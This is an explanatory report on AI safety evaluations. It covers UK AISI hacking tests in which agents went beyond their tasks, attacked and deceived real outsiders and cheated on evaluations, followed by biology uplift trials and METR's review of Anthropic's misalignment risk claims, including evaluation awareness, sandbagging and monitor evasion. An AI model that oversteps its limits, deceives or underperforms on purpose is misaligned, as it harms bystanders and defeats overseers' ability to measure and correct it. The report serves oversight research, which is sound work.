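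According to UK AISI, the agents were trying to finish the task. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where the instructions were correct. The institute had not told them what they must not do on the internet, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

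It is still unclear whether the agents knew that their targets were real. In Anthropic's tests, Claude had been told that they were not, and UK AISI found the evidence in its own case mixed. The answer matters for judging propensity, because a model that attacks strangers it thinks are part of an exercise has a different fault from one that knows they are real, although the strangers are equally at risk. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested, but here a mistaken belief that everything was a test could have made it behave worse.

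Alspach (2026) pointed out in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that the deception was new, since nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new products. UK AISI's report makes this hard to believe, because the institute sells no models and the report embarrasses it.

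UK AISI described the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover in controlled tests. The discovery was useful, but "controlled" overstates how closely the institute supervised the test. The activity had gone on for up to three days, and the institute noticed it through general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the test as it ran.

### UK AISI's pause and its new rules

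UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and committed to making three changes before restarting them. On 1 October, about two months later, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three with help from the NCSC and could resume most testing. It called this a first phase, with more work to come.

The first change is tighter control of internet access. The institute now restricts connections in its cyber ranges, as it already did in its other evaluations. Agents in these tests used to have access by default, but now staff have to justify giving it to them.

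The second is live monitoring that can flag or block an action during the test. This would have mattered in July, when agents had days to act.

The third concerns test design. Evaluators should assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also have to check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. The faulty puzzles in the joint exercises only spoiled some scores, but an agent with internet access may look for other ways to succeed if its task seems impossible.

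In a later analysis, UK AISI (2026) also examined alignment failures, in which a model fails to act as people intend or to respect the limits they set. It concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is the right priority, because evaluators run these tests partly to find out how a model behaves, so they cannot rely on good behaviour to keep the test safe.

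Evaluators can study some of this behaviour without the internet. On 28 September, before it announced the return to most testing, UK AISI published a study in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The study put nobody outside the simulations at risk, and its result suggests the problem is not limited to Anthropic's models.

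### Realism, containment and what a standard should require

Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what the model could do. Experts interviewed by Alspach after the OpenAI incident thought that the most capable hacking models might nevertheless need fully isolated test environments. Isolation can also make it easier for a model to recognise a test. In April, UK AISI put an agent in a closed environment and found that it could name the institute and work out who one of its operators was, despite measures to prevent this. A network with no outside connections gives a model even more evidence that it is being tested.

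Still, making a test less realistic doesn't always make it less valid. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and CAISI had caught models looking up answers online. Cutting the internet connection removes one way to cheat. An agent may lose little from being offline if evaluators install the usual tools beforehand. They could measure the loss by running a harmless task both online and offline.

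Access also limits how completely evaluators can isolate a test. CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so some connection to the developer has to stay open unless the developer hands over the weights. Evaluators can still isolate the machine that runs the agent's commands, leaving it a single monitored link to the model.

The incidents had different causes, which is a good reason to put containment in a testing standard rather than leave it to each team's judgement. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, so a stronger one would have helped. Anthropic's partner built tests in which the barrier was missing, and needed someone to check the connection before the first run. UK AISI had chosen to leave access open, and needed to review that decision each time a more capable model arrived. A standard could require all of these measures, along with live monitoring, a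 tested way to stop a run, and disclosure when something goes wrong.

Containment should be part of the measurement procedure because it affects the score. Two teams testing the same model may get different results if only one gives it internet access, so reports should describe the model's internet access just as they state the token budget. Containment should also be a requirement for a competent tester. The people the agents targeted had not agreed to take part and gained nothing from the test, and a tester facing a launch deadline has reasons to skip a check that protects only strangers.

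*Securing AI testing environments*, a voluntary Australian government guide from 12 November 2026, advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to give it limited permissions that they can quickly withdraw, and to practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns them not to rely only on instructions or on the model's own safeguards. On that advice, it would not have been enough just to tell UK AISI's agents to leave real people alone.

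But guidance did not prevent the British incident. In August 2025, nearly a year earlier, UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* had warned that models become harder to evaluate safely as they become more capable. The institute knew this and still did not act on it in time, which suggests that someone outside the team should check containment before a high-risk test begins. The US government's classified cyber benchmark needs this check at least as much, because outsiders are less likely to hear about a failure there.

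A formal standard is still some way off. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out practices that could later inform one, but says the institute does not want to impose requirements on developers. It also says that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. OpenAI's pause in training that September, after a research model gained limited internet access, supports this. Rules that apply only to the final test before release would not cover that period.

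Strict rules would require live monitoring and secure networks, which are expensive. Small evaluators may be unable to afford them, which would leave more of the testing to developers and governments. Shared secure facilities could reduce the cost. The rules could also cover only tests in which an agent can run code with its safeguards reduced, since multiple-choice tests don't carry a comparable containment risk.

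## Uplift studies and whether AI helps people do harmful tasks

In the hacking tests, the model carried out the attack itself. Making a biological weapon takes physical work that a person would mostly have to do, so the risk depends on how much a model helps that person. An uplift study measures this help directly. Researchers give some people an AI system and others only the resources they would otherwise have, then compare how well the two groups do the same task.

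Hands-on studies of this kind are rare, and much of the concern about AI and biology comes from question-and-answer benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the leading models were outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. Those scores are good evidence that the models hold expert information, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could extract and use it.

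### What expert questions leave out

The people who write benchmark questions know the field, so they use the right terms and include only the details that matter. A beginner has to work these out alone. When a loaf fails to rise, a baker asks about the yeast, the temperature and the time, while a beginner may only ask why the bread is flat. The beginner is also less likely to notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

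Some of what experts know is hard to put into words. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, and people usually learn it by practising or watching someone else. In biology, it includes judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

A benchmark can also understate how much a model helps. A trained user can correct the model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions, so they may get further with the model than you would expect from its score on single questions.

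### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, the evaluator recruits people who resemble the attackers of concern, chooses a task, and assigns each person at random to work with or without AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more able or more determined than those who don't. Graders should not know which group each participant was in. The evaluator should also fix the main outcome in advance, since a study that measures twenty outcomes will probably find a difference in at least one by chance.

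The meaning of an uplift result depends on what the comparison group can use. If the group has no resources, the measured uplift includes any help its members could have found through a search engine. If they have an older AI model, the study measures only what the new model adds to the old one.

On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published NIST's draft guidance for uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). "SI" here means AI. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. The draft is separate from AI 800-2, NIST's advice on automated benchmarks.

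SP 2400-801 is an initial draft and may change a lot. The final version will probably be voluntary, like NIST's other testing guidance. An agreed method would be useful because the biological studies published in 2026 differ even on whom to compare and how to count participants who drop out.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions or human guidance.

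The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how often they would refuse.

The main outcome, which Active Site had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. The p-values in the table give the probability of a gap in the AI group's favour at least as large as the one observed if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

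| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

On the main outcome, the AI group did slightly worse. The 95 per cent interval around the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is too wide to be reassuring because the data are consistent with both a large drop in success and more than a doubling.

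The best evidence of uplift comes from cell culture, one of the core tasks. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. The last row leaves out 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions, whom the first two rows count as failures. This shows the effect on people who persisted, but it weakens the protection of random assignment, because AI may have influenced who persisted. That row is also one of many comparisons in the paper, so the lowest p-value deserves some suspicion.

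Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and suggest that this probably rules out an average effect larger than 2.6-fold. That seems fair for novices doing a single task with the AI models of that summer. Gains on single tasks could compound over a long project, although the estimate from the same statistical model for the three core tasks together was no higher, at 1.32.

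The AI group also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. So AI helped people start and keep going more than it helped them finish. With another month, more of the AI group might have finished, but the trial can't show whether they would have.

Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and the charity-backed group Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The Forum represents AI companies, so a finding of little uplift suits some of its members. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered the trial in advance and used blind marking, so it is hard to see how the funders could have steered the result.

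### The newer studies, which need no laboratory

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. It tested biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with a technical background and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

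This is good evidence that AI helps beginners answer hard biology questions. The exact multiple is a less reliable guide to how much it would help other people, because only ten people did the written tasks and one or two unusually persistent participants could affect it a lot. A ratio can also be large simply because the comparison group gets very little right.

The newest trial is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Beam's developer asked novices to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. The novices did no laboratory work. One group used a pre-launch version of Beam, and the other used Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that the US and UK institutes had tested for hacking ability. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the report describes the trial as small and limited to one pathogen.

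A company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably compare it with Kimi K3, because attackers can already download Kimi K3. But if the study finds no difference between Beam and Kimi K3, both could still be helping novices a great deal. The comparison also shifts as models improve. If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each may find only a small increase while the total help available to an attacker grows considerably. Researchers could measure that total by adding a third group with only the internet, but this would require recruiting more people.

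The Beam trial also excluded a participant who didn't finish. Active Site counted participants who didn't finish as failures, which is the safer choice, especially in a small trial where one person can noticeably change the result.

### Why the results differ

The results of the laboratory trial and the computer-based study are compatible, because they test different steps between a model's knowledge and a person's success. The computer-based study measures whether a novice can get a correct answer from a model. Several of its task sets are existing benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so it resembles a benchmark that novices answer with a model's help. In the laboratory, the novice also has to recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand, often over several days.

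Active Site chose its models partly because they did well on benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so weak models are not a good explanation for the gap. The participants' records suggest better explanations. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but was about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

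The novices may also have used the models badly. Some barely used them, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This suggests that more use alone would not have closed the gap, but we can learn little from it about what skilled use could do.

A later analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that researchers overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and that trials like this one therefore understate the risk. One of Active Site's results partly supports this. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, so this result doesn't show that the barriers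 are low in general.

### How small an effect 153 people can reveal

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. If *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 8.6 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 8.6 corresponds to 90 per cent power and a 5 per cent risk of finding uplift where there is none. The gap between the two rates is squared, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

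Active Site expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. For those rates, the formula gives a little over 70 people per group, close to the 75 the researchers planned for. They recruited enough people, but the tasks were much harder than expected.

Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 76 in the AI group. Given the internet group's rate, the trial had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an increase only if the AI group's true success rate was at least about 23 per cent, roughly three and a half times as high. The AI group would have needed about 13 successes for a statistically significant result.

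To detect a doubling, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, or around 109,000 hours of participants' time on Active Site's schedule. Detecting a 1.42-fold increase would take more than 1,600 people in each group. The researchers calculated that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, also cites the high failure rates in both groups as a limit on the trial's power.

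Easier tasks make a trial more sensitive, which is a good reason to measure intermediate steps. About 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, and a trial of the same size could reliably detect a rise from that rate to about 77 per cent, or 1.4 times the starting rate. But an early step is further from the harm, and helping many people complete it may matter little if nearly all of them fail at a later one. A larger pilot study would help evaluators choose tasks that are neither too easy nor nearly impossible.

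As with repeated runs of a model, "no significant difference" can mean that the test was too small. A report should give the interval and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. Without them, a reader can't tell whether "no significant uplift" describes the Active Site trial or one with 3,000 participants.

### How much uplift is too much

Statistical significance also doesn't show that an effect is large enough to matter, because a huge trial could detect a trivial improvement. Nor does a lack of significance rule out a dangerous improvement, since a small trial could miss it. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice.

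*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for deciding whether a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift exceeds a threshold. Two of the criteria are that the uplift must concern attacks aimed at 100 or more casualties, and that the model's help must lead to success in producing and deploying a weapon with a given frequency across users.

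The second criterion is useful because it uses actual success rates instead of ratios. Doubling someone's chance of success still leaves it tiny if it was one in a million, but raises it to one in ten if it was 5 per cent. Somebody still has to choose the frequency, which should depend on how many people might try and how much damage each could do, and no trial can supply those figures. The criterion is also very hard to test directly, because nobody can ethically let participants produce and deploy a weapon.

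### Harmless tasks and paid students

Every public trial therefore uses a harmless stand-in, and the choice of stand-in can bias the result in either direction. Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks, and never asked them to combine the tasks into one project. Because a real attacker would have to do everything the trial left out, success in the trial does not show that a novice could complete the real project, and failure suggests that the real project would be even harder.

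But the omitted parts include planning and organisation, where written advice may help more than it does in laboratory work. A trial limited to hands-on work could therefore find little uplift even if AI made the whole project much easier. The Beam trial, in contrast, covers planning but no hands-on work. A single trial could have the same people plan a harmless project, obtain approved materials for it and carry it out. This would be expensive, but it would show whether a better plan leads to a better result.

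The participants are a weaker part of the study. Active Site paid them by the hour, banned them from studying the tasks outside sessions and blocked all outside help. A real attacker might work for years, have colleagues or already hold a biology degree. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no sign that experience changed the effect, but it checked this only for cell culture and had recruited only people with little experience.

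The average participant may also be the wrong person to study, because harm could come from the most capable one per cent of those who try. A trial with 77 people in its AI group is likely to include about one such person. Evaluators can partly address this by running separate trials for people with some training, which would be more useful as a next step than another trial of complete beginners. Recruitment will be difficult because skilled biologists are scarcer than students and less likely to have eight weeks free. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports that RAND, a research organisation, has listed recruitment, realism and statistical power among the main problems of such trials.

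### Trials that finish after the model is out of date

Active Site's trial held its last session on 22 August 2025, and the results came out six months later. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so the results reflect access to a changing set of models from mid-2025 and can't show how much any one of them helped. Developers have since released much stronger models.

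This objection rules out using the trial to declare a current model safe. Hong and colleagues warn that it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier, or of what people could do with extra tools built around a model. Slow trials are better at establishing a danger than at ruling one out. If this trial had found substantial uplift, the finding would have stayed valid for longer, because newer models are unlikely to be less helpful unless their developers add safeguards.

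The Beam trial was faster because it left out laboratory work. It tested a pre-launch version of the model, and the developer could use the result in its risk assessment. Evaluators could also save time by rerunning the Active Site tasks with new models and comparing the results with those of the original internet-only group. This would roughly halve the number of participants needed, but people recruited a year later might differ from the original participants, and ordinary search engines now show AI answers that Active Site had to block.

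Slow laboratory trials can also help evaluators interpret quick computer-based tests. If several trials showed how much uplift to expect from a given test score, evaluators could run the quick tests on each new model and estimate uplift from its score. One trial is far too few to establish that relationship. Frequent human testing also takes a lot of resources, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has emphasised, so governments or industry groups would probably have to share the cost.

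### Results withheld for security

Testers have a good reason to keep some findings secret, because a detailed report of a successful trial could show an attacker which advice worked and where novices went wrong. But secrecy also lets a developer publish only the reassuring trials, and readers can't check a claim of "no meaningful uplift" if they don't know how many people took part.

Most of what readers need for that check reveals nothing about how to make a weapon. This includes the number of participants, their general background, the comparison group, the success rates and the interval. The *Beam Model Technical Report* identifies its agent only as "a single high harm pathogen", which is enough for readers to see that the result may not apply to other pathogens. Active Site's advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing its paper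 before authorising publication. Specialists could discuss the more sensitive details in a closed forum such as the Consortium's chemical and biological task group.

Evaluators could also register each trial publicly before it starts, as Active Site did, and leave out the pathogen's name if necessary. Outsiders would then know that the trial existed and what it was meant to measure, and could ask why if no result appeared.

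## METR's review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk was low

The hacking and biology tests mostly concern people who might misuse a model. Developers also use capability results to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic made such an argument in August 2026. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, published a review of it on 20 October. METR thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage. It was much less convinced by the evidence that they were not misaligned.

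### Anthropic's claim and the evidence for it

A misaligned model is, roughly, one that works towards something its developers and users would object to. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's more exact definition, which applies to a single computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's written principles for its models). This definition excludes honest mistakes but includes hidden scheming, even when the output looks harmless.

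Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model, Model 2, which the company did not plan to release. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it raised the rating from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The assessment considers eight ways a model could do catastrophic damage, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding back doors in code, or escaping the company's control and running elsewhere.

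Anthropic defines risk as the catastrophic harm to expect after safeguards have done their work. For each kind of misalignment, this is a product of three factors:

risk = *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment and describes its estimates in words.

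| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Most of this depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the checks Anthropic uses to oversee them. In the company's tests, the models were poor at disguising their actions and at doing complex reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to misbehave, an assessment of how the current models behave in tests, and its monitoring of internal use.

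Anthropic acknowledges that if its claim about covert capabilities were false, many of its other claims would fail. Its estimates of all three factors would then be too low, because a model that hides its behaviour well is more likely to have undetected faults, can do more damage with them, and gets past more safeguards. If each factor were three times Anthropic's estimate, the risk would be 27 times as high as estimated.

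### What METR saw and what the public did not

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter METR's conclusions.

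The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version had reason to feel more reassured than the reviewers did. There may be good security reasons to keep such examples private, but Anthropic could have told readers that they weakened its case without revealing what they were.

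METR's access has since improved. Since 15 October, six of its staff have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.

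### The argument from inability

METR agrees with Anthropic mainly because, it argues, the model lacks at least one of the abilities a catastrophic plan requires, so the plan would fail whatever the model's aims. In the formula, *h* and *u* stay small even if *p* is large.

An argument from the model's limited abilities doesn't require anyone to know its aims. Anthropic could watch a model behave well a thousand times and still not know what it would do when it had more to gain. But if the model can't carry out a long plan without making mistakes that someone notices, it can't do so when it has more to gain either.

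The argument can fail if causing the harm takes less ability than expected. thezvi objects that Anthropic concentrates on models that set out to do damage and neglects harm they cause while pursuing something else. This objection is reasonable, because the agents that attacked outsiders during the summer's hacking tests were apparently trying to finish their tasks. But Anthropic's claim concerns catastrophes, and those incidents fell far short of one.

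The argument also fails if the model has the ability and the tests missed it. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk, and they judged its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They could still agree that the risk was low, since someone who sees a one in ten chance that the risk is high can think it is probably low. But that is a lot of doubt when the possible outcome is a catastrophe.

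METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field suggested that the model could not do so. In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic mostly because of the models' limited capabilities.

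### Why the argument expires

Evidence that one model lacks an ability also applies to weaker models, but not to stronger ones. Anthropic (2025) recognised this in its first misalignment risk report, on Claude Opus 4. The report extended the analysis to the similar Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

By the following summer, the models were much closer to doing Anthropic's own work. On the company's test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, according to thezvi. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

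Once a model is capable enough to carry out a harmful plan, its developer has to show that the model would not try or that safeguards would stop it. METR trusted these two parts of Anthropic's case least. Neither gets stronger just because models improve, so Anthropic needs better evidence on both before it can no longer argue that its models are incapable of carrying out such a plan.

### How METR measures time horizons

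METR's best-known measure of how fast models are improving is the time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5 as an example, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model itself may finish such a task much faster.

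To estimate a horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

In this formula, *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is one half. The formula resembles NIST's formula for benchmark questions, but uses human time as the measure of difficulty.

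*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months.

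Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year. At that rate, they grew by about 85 per cent in the 97 days between the date Anthropic's report covers and the publication of METR's review. The review was therefore somewhat out of date as a guide to the newest models when it was published, though not as a judgement of the July models.

A model with a 27-hour horizon can fail at shorter tasks and succeed at longer ones. Suppose *b* is 0.6, with a natural logarithm on the left of the formula. The model would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about five and a half hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. This drop in reliability supports the argument from inability when a single mistake would make a plan fail. But the same model would succeed about 12 per cent of the time on tasks of 270 hours, ten times its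 horizon, which is too often to call it unable to do them, especially if it can try again.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But if those times were all too long or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR had also averaged only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

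ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might affect the doubling time as well.

### Running out of hard tasks

A test can show the limit of a model's ability only if some of its tasks are too hard for the model. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), so the group has had to keep adding longer ones.

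In June, two months before Anthropic published its report, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, one of the two main models in the report. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, and could not find one. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research task. These are sensible reasons, but they rest on the evaluators' judgement of a few mistakes.

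Long tasks are expensive to build because people have to do them first. Timing three experts on each of 40 week-long tasks would take 4,800 working hours, or two to three years of one person's work. Sometimes no one finishes a task, so METR has to estimate how long it would take. A fault in the instructions may also go unnoticed until someone has spent days on the task.

Grading is even harder. A program can check whether software works, but a month of research has no answer key, and experts may disagree about its quality. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that it may not extend to other work.

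For this reason, METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but on coding and optimisation they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

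The argument from inability may therefore last longer for some kinds of harm than for others. Planting a back door mostly takes programming, where models are strongest, while influencing a government's decisions over several months takes judgement, where they still look weak. But Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, so weak judgement may not prevent this kind of harm for long.

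METR has also looked for evidence outside its standard tests. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evidence included eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR also considered how models perform in the real world and what nobody has yet seen them do. That last kind of evidence is fairly strong for a model with millions of users, many of whom want to get the most out of it, but much weaker for Model 2, which only Anthropic uses.

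### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can weaken the part of a safety argument that rests on how a model chooses to behave, since the model may be behaving well only because it recognises the test. A capability score is still accurate if the model recognises the test but tries its best.

Anthropic has examined a model's internal activity as well as its written output to measure how often it registers a possible test. A blog post by harshitrathod (2026) about the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's published account of the model, reports that in about 29 per cent of behavioural test transcripts, Mythos Preview's internal activity reflected the possibility of a test but its written output did not mention it. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough, together with its other evidence, to remain confident in the results.

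The 29 per cent figure shows that searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test will miss some cases. It is not the share of results that were wrong, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it or acting differently. A comparison of the model's behaviour in transcripts with and without this suspicion would be more useful.

The incident in UK AISI's hacking tests led to a dispute between UK AISI and Anthropic over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. They disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models knowing they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one from test awareness may not.

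Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. thezvi adds that awareness would undermine the tests most if the model were dangerously misaligned. This seems right, because a well-meaning model has no reason to behave differently when it notices a test.

### Sandbagging and how testers look for it

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a more direct reason to doubt a low capability score. It also exposes a circularity in the argument from inability. The argument is supposed to hold whatever the model's aims, but a low score is evidence of inability only if the model was trying, and a model with bad aims may have a reason not to try.

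If a model suspected a test in 29 per cent of attempts and failed on purpose each time, a true success rate of 51 per cent would appear as 36 per cent. In the invented hospital test, where the developer's threshold was 50 per cent, that would be enough to hide a dangerous model. This is a worst case, and the 29 per cent figure is not evidence that Mythos Preview failed on purpose.

Repeated attempts help if the model's suspicion varies randomly between attempts. The chance that such a model would suspect all ten attempts at a task is about four in a million, so a count of tasks solved at least once would barely change. But if something about a particular task always makes the model suspicious, it will fail every attempt.

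Testers mainly respond by reading what the model wrote as it worked. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. Finding these cases makes the conclusion more credible because it shows that the method can detect at least some misconduct. The method works less well for reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

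METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The checklist is useful because a developer knows things about a model's training that no outside test could reveal, but it relies on the developer to answer honestly. METR has since begun testing monitoring systems directly, checking whether they catch agents doing side tasks and whether the agents can evade them.

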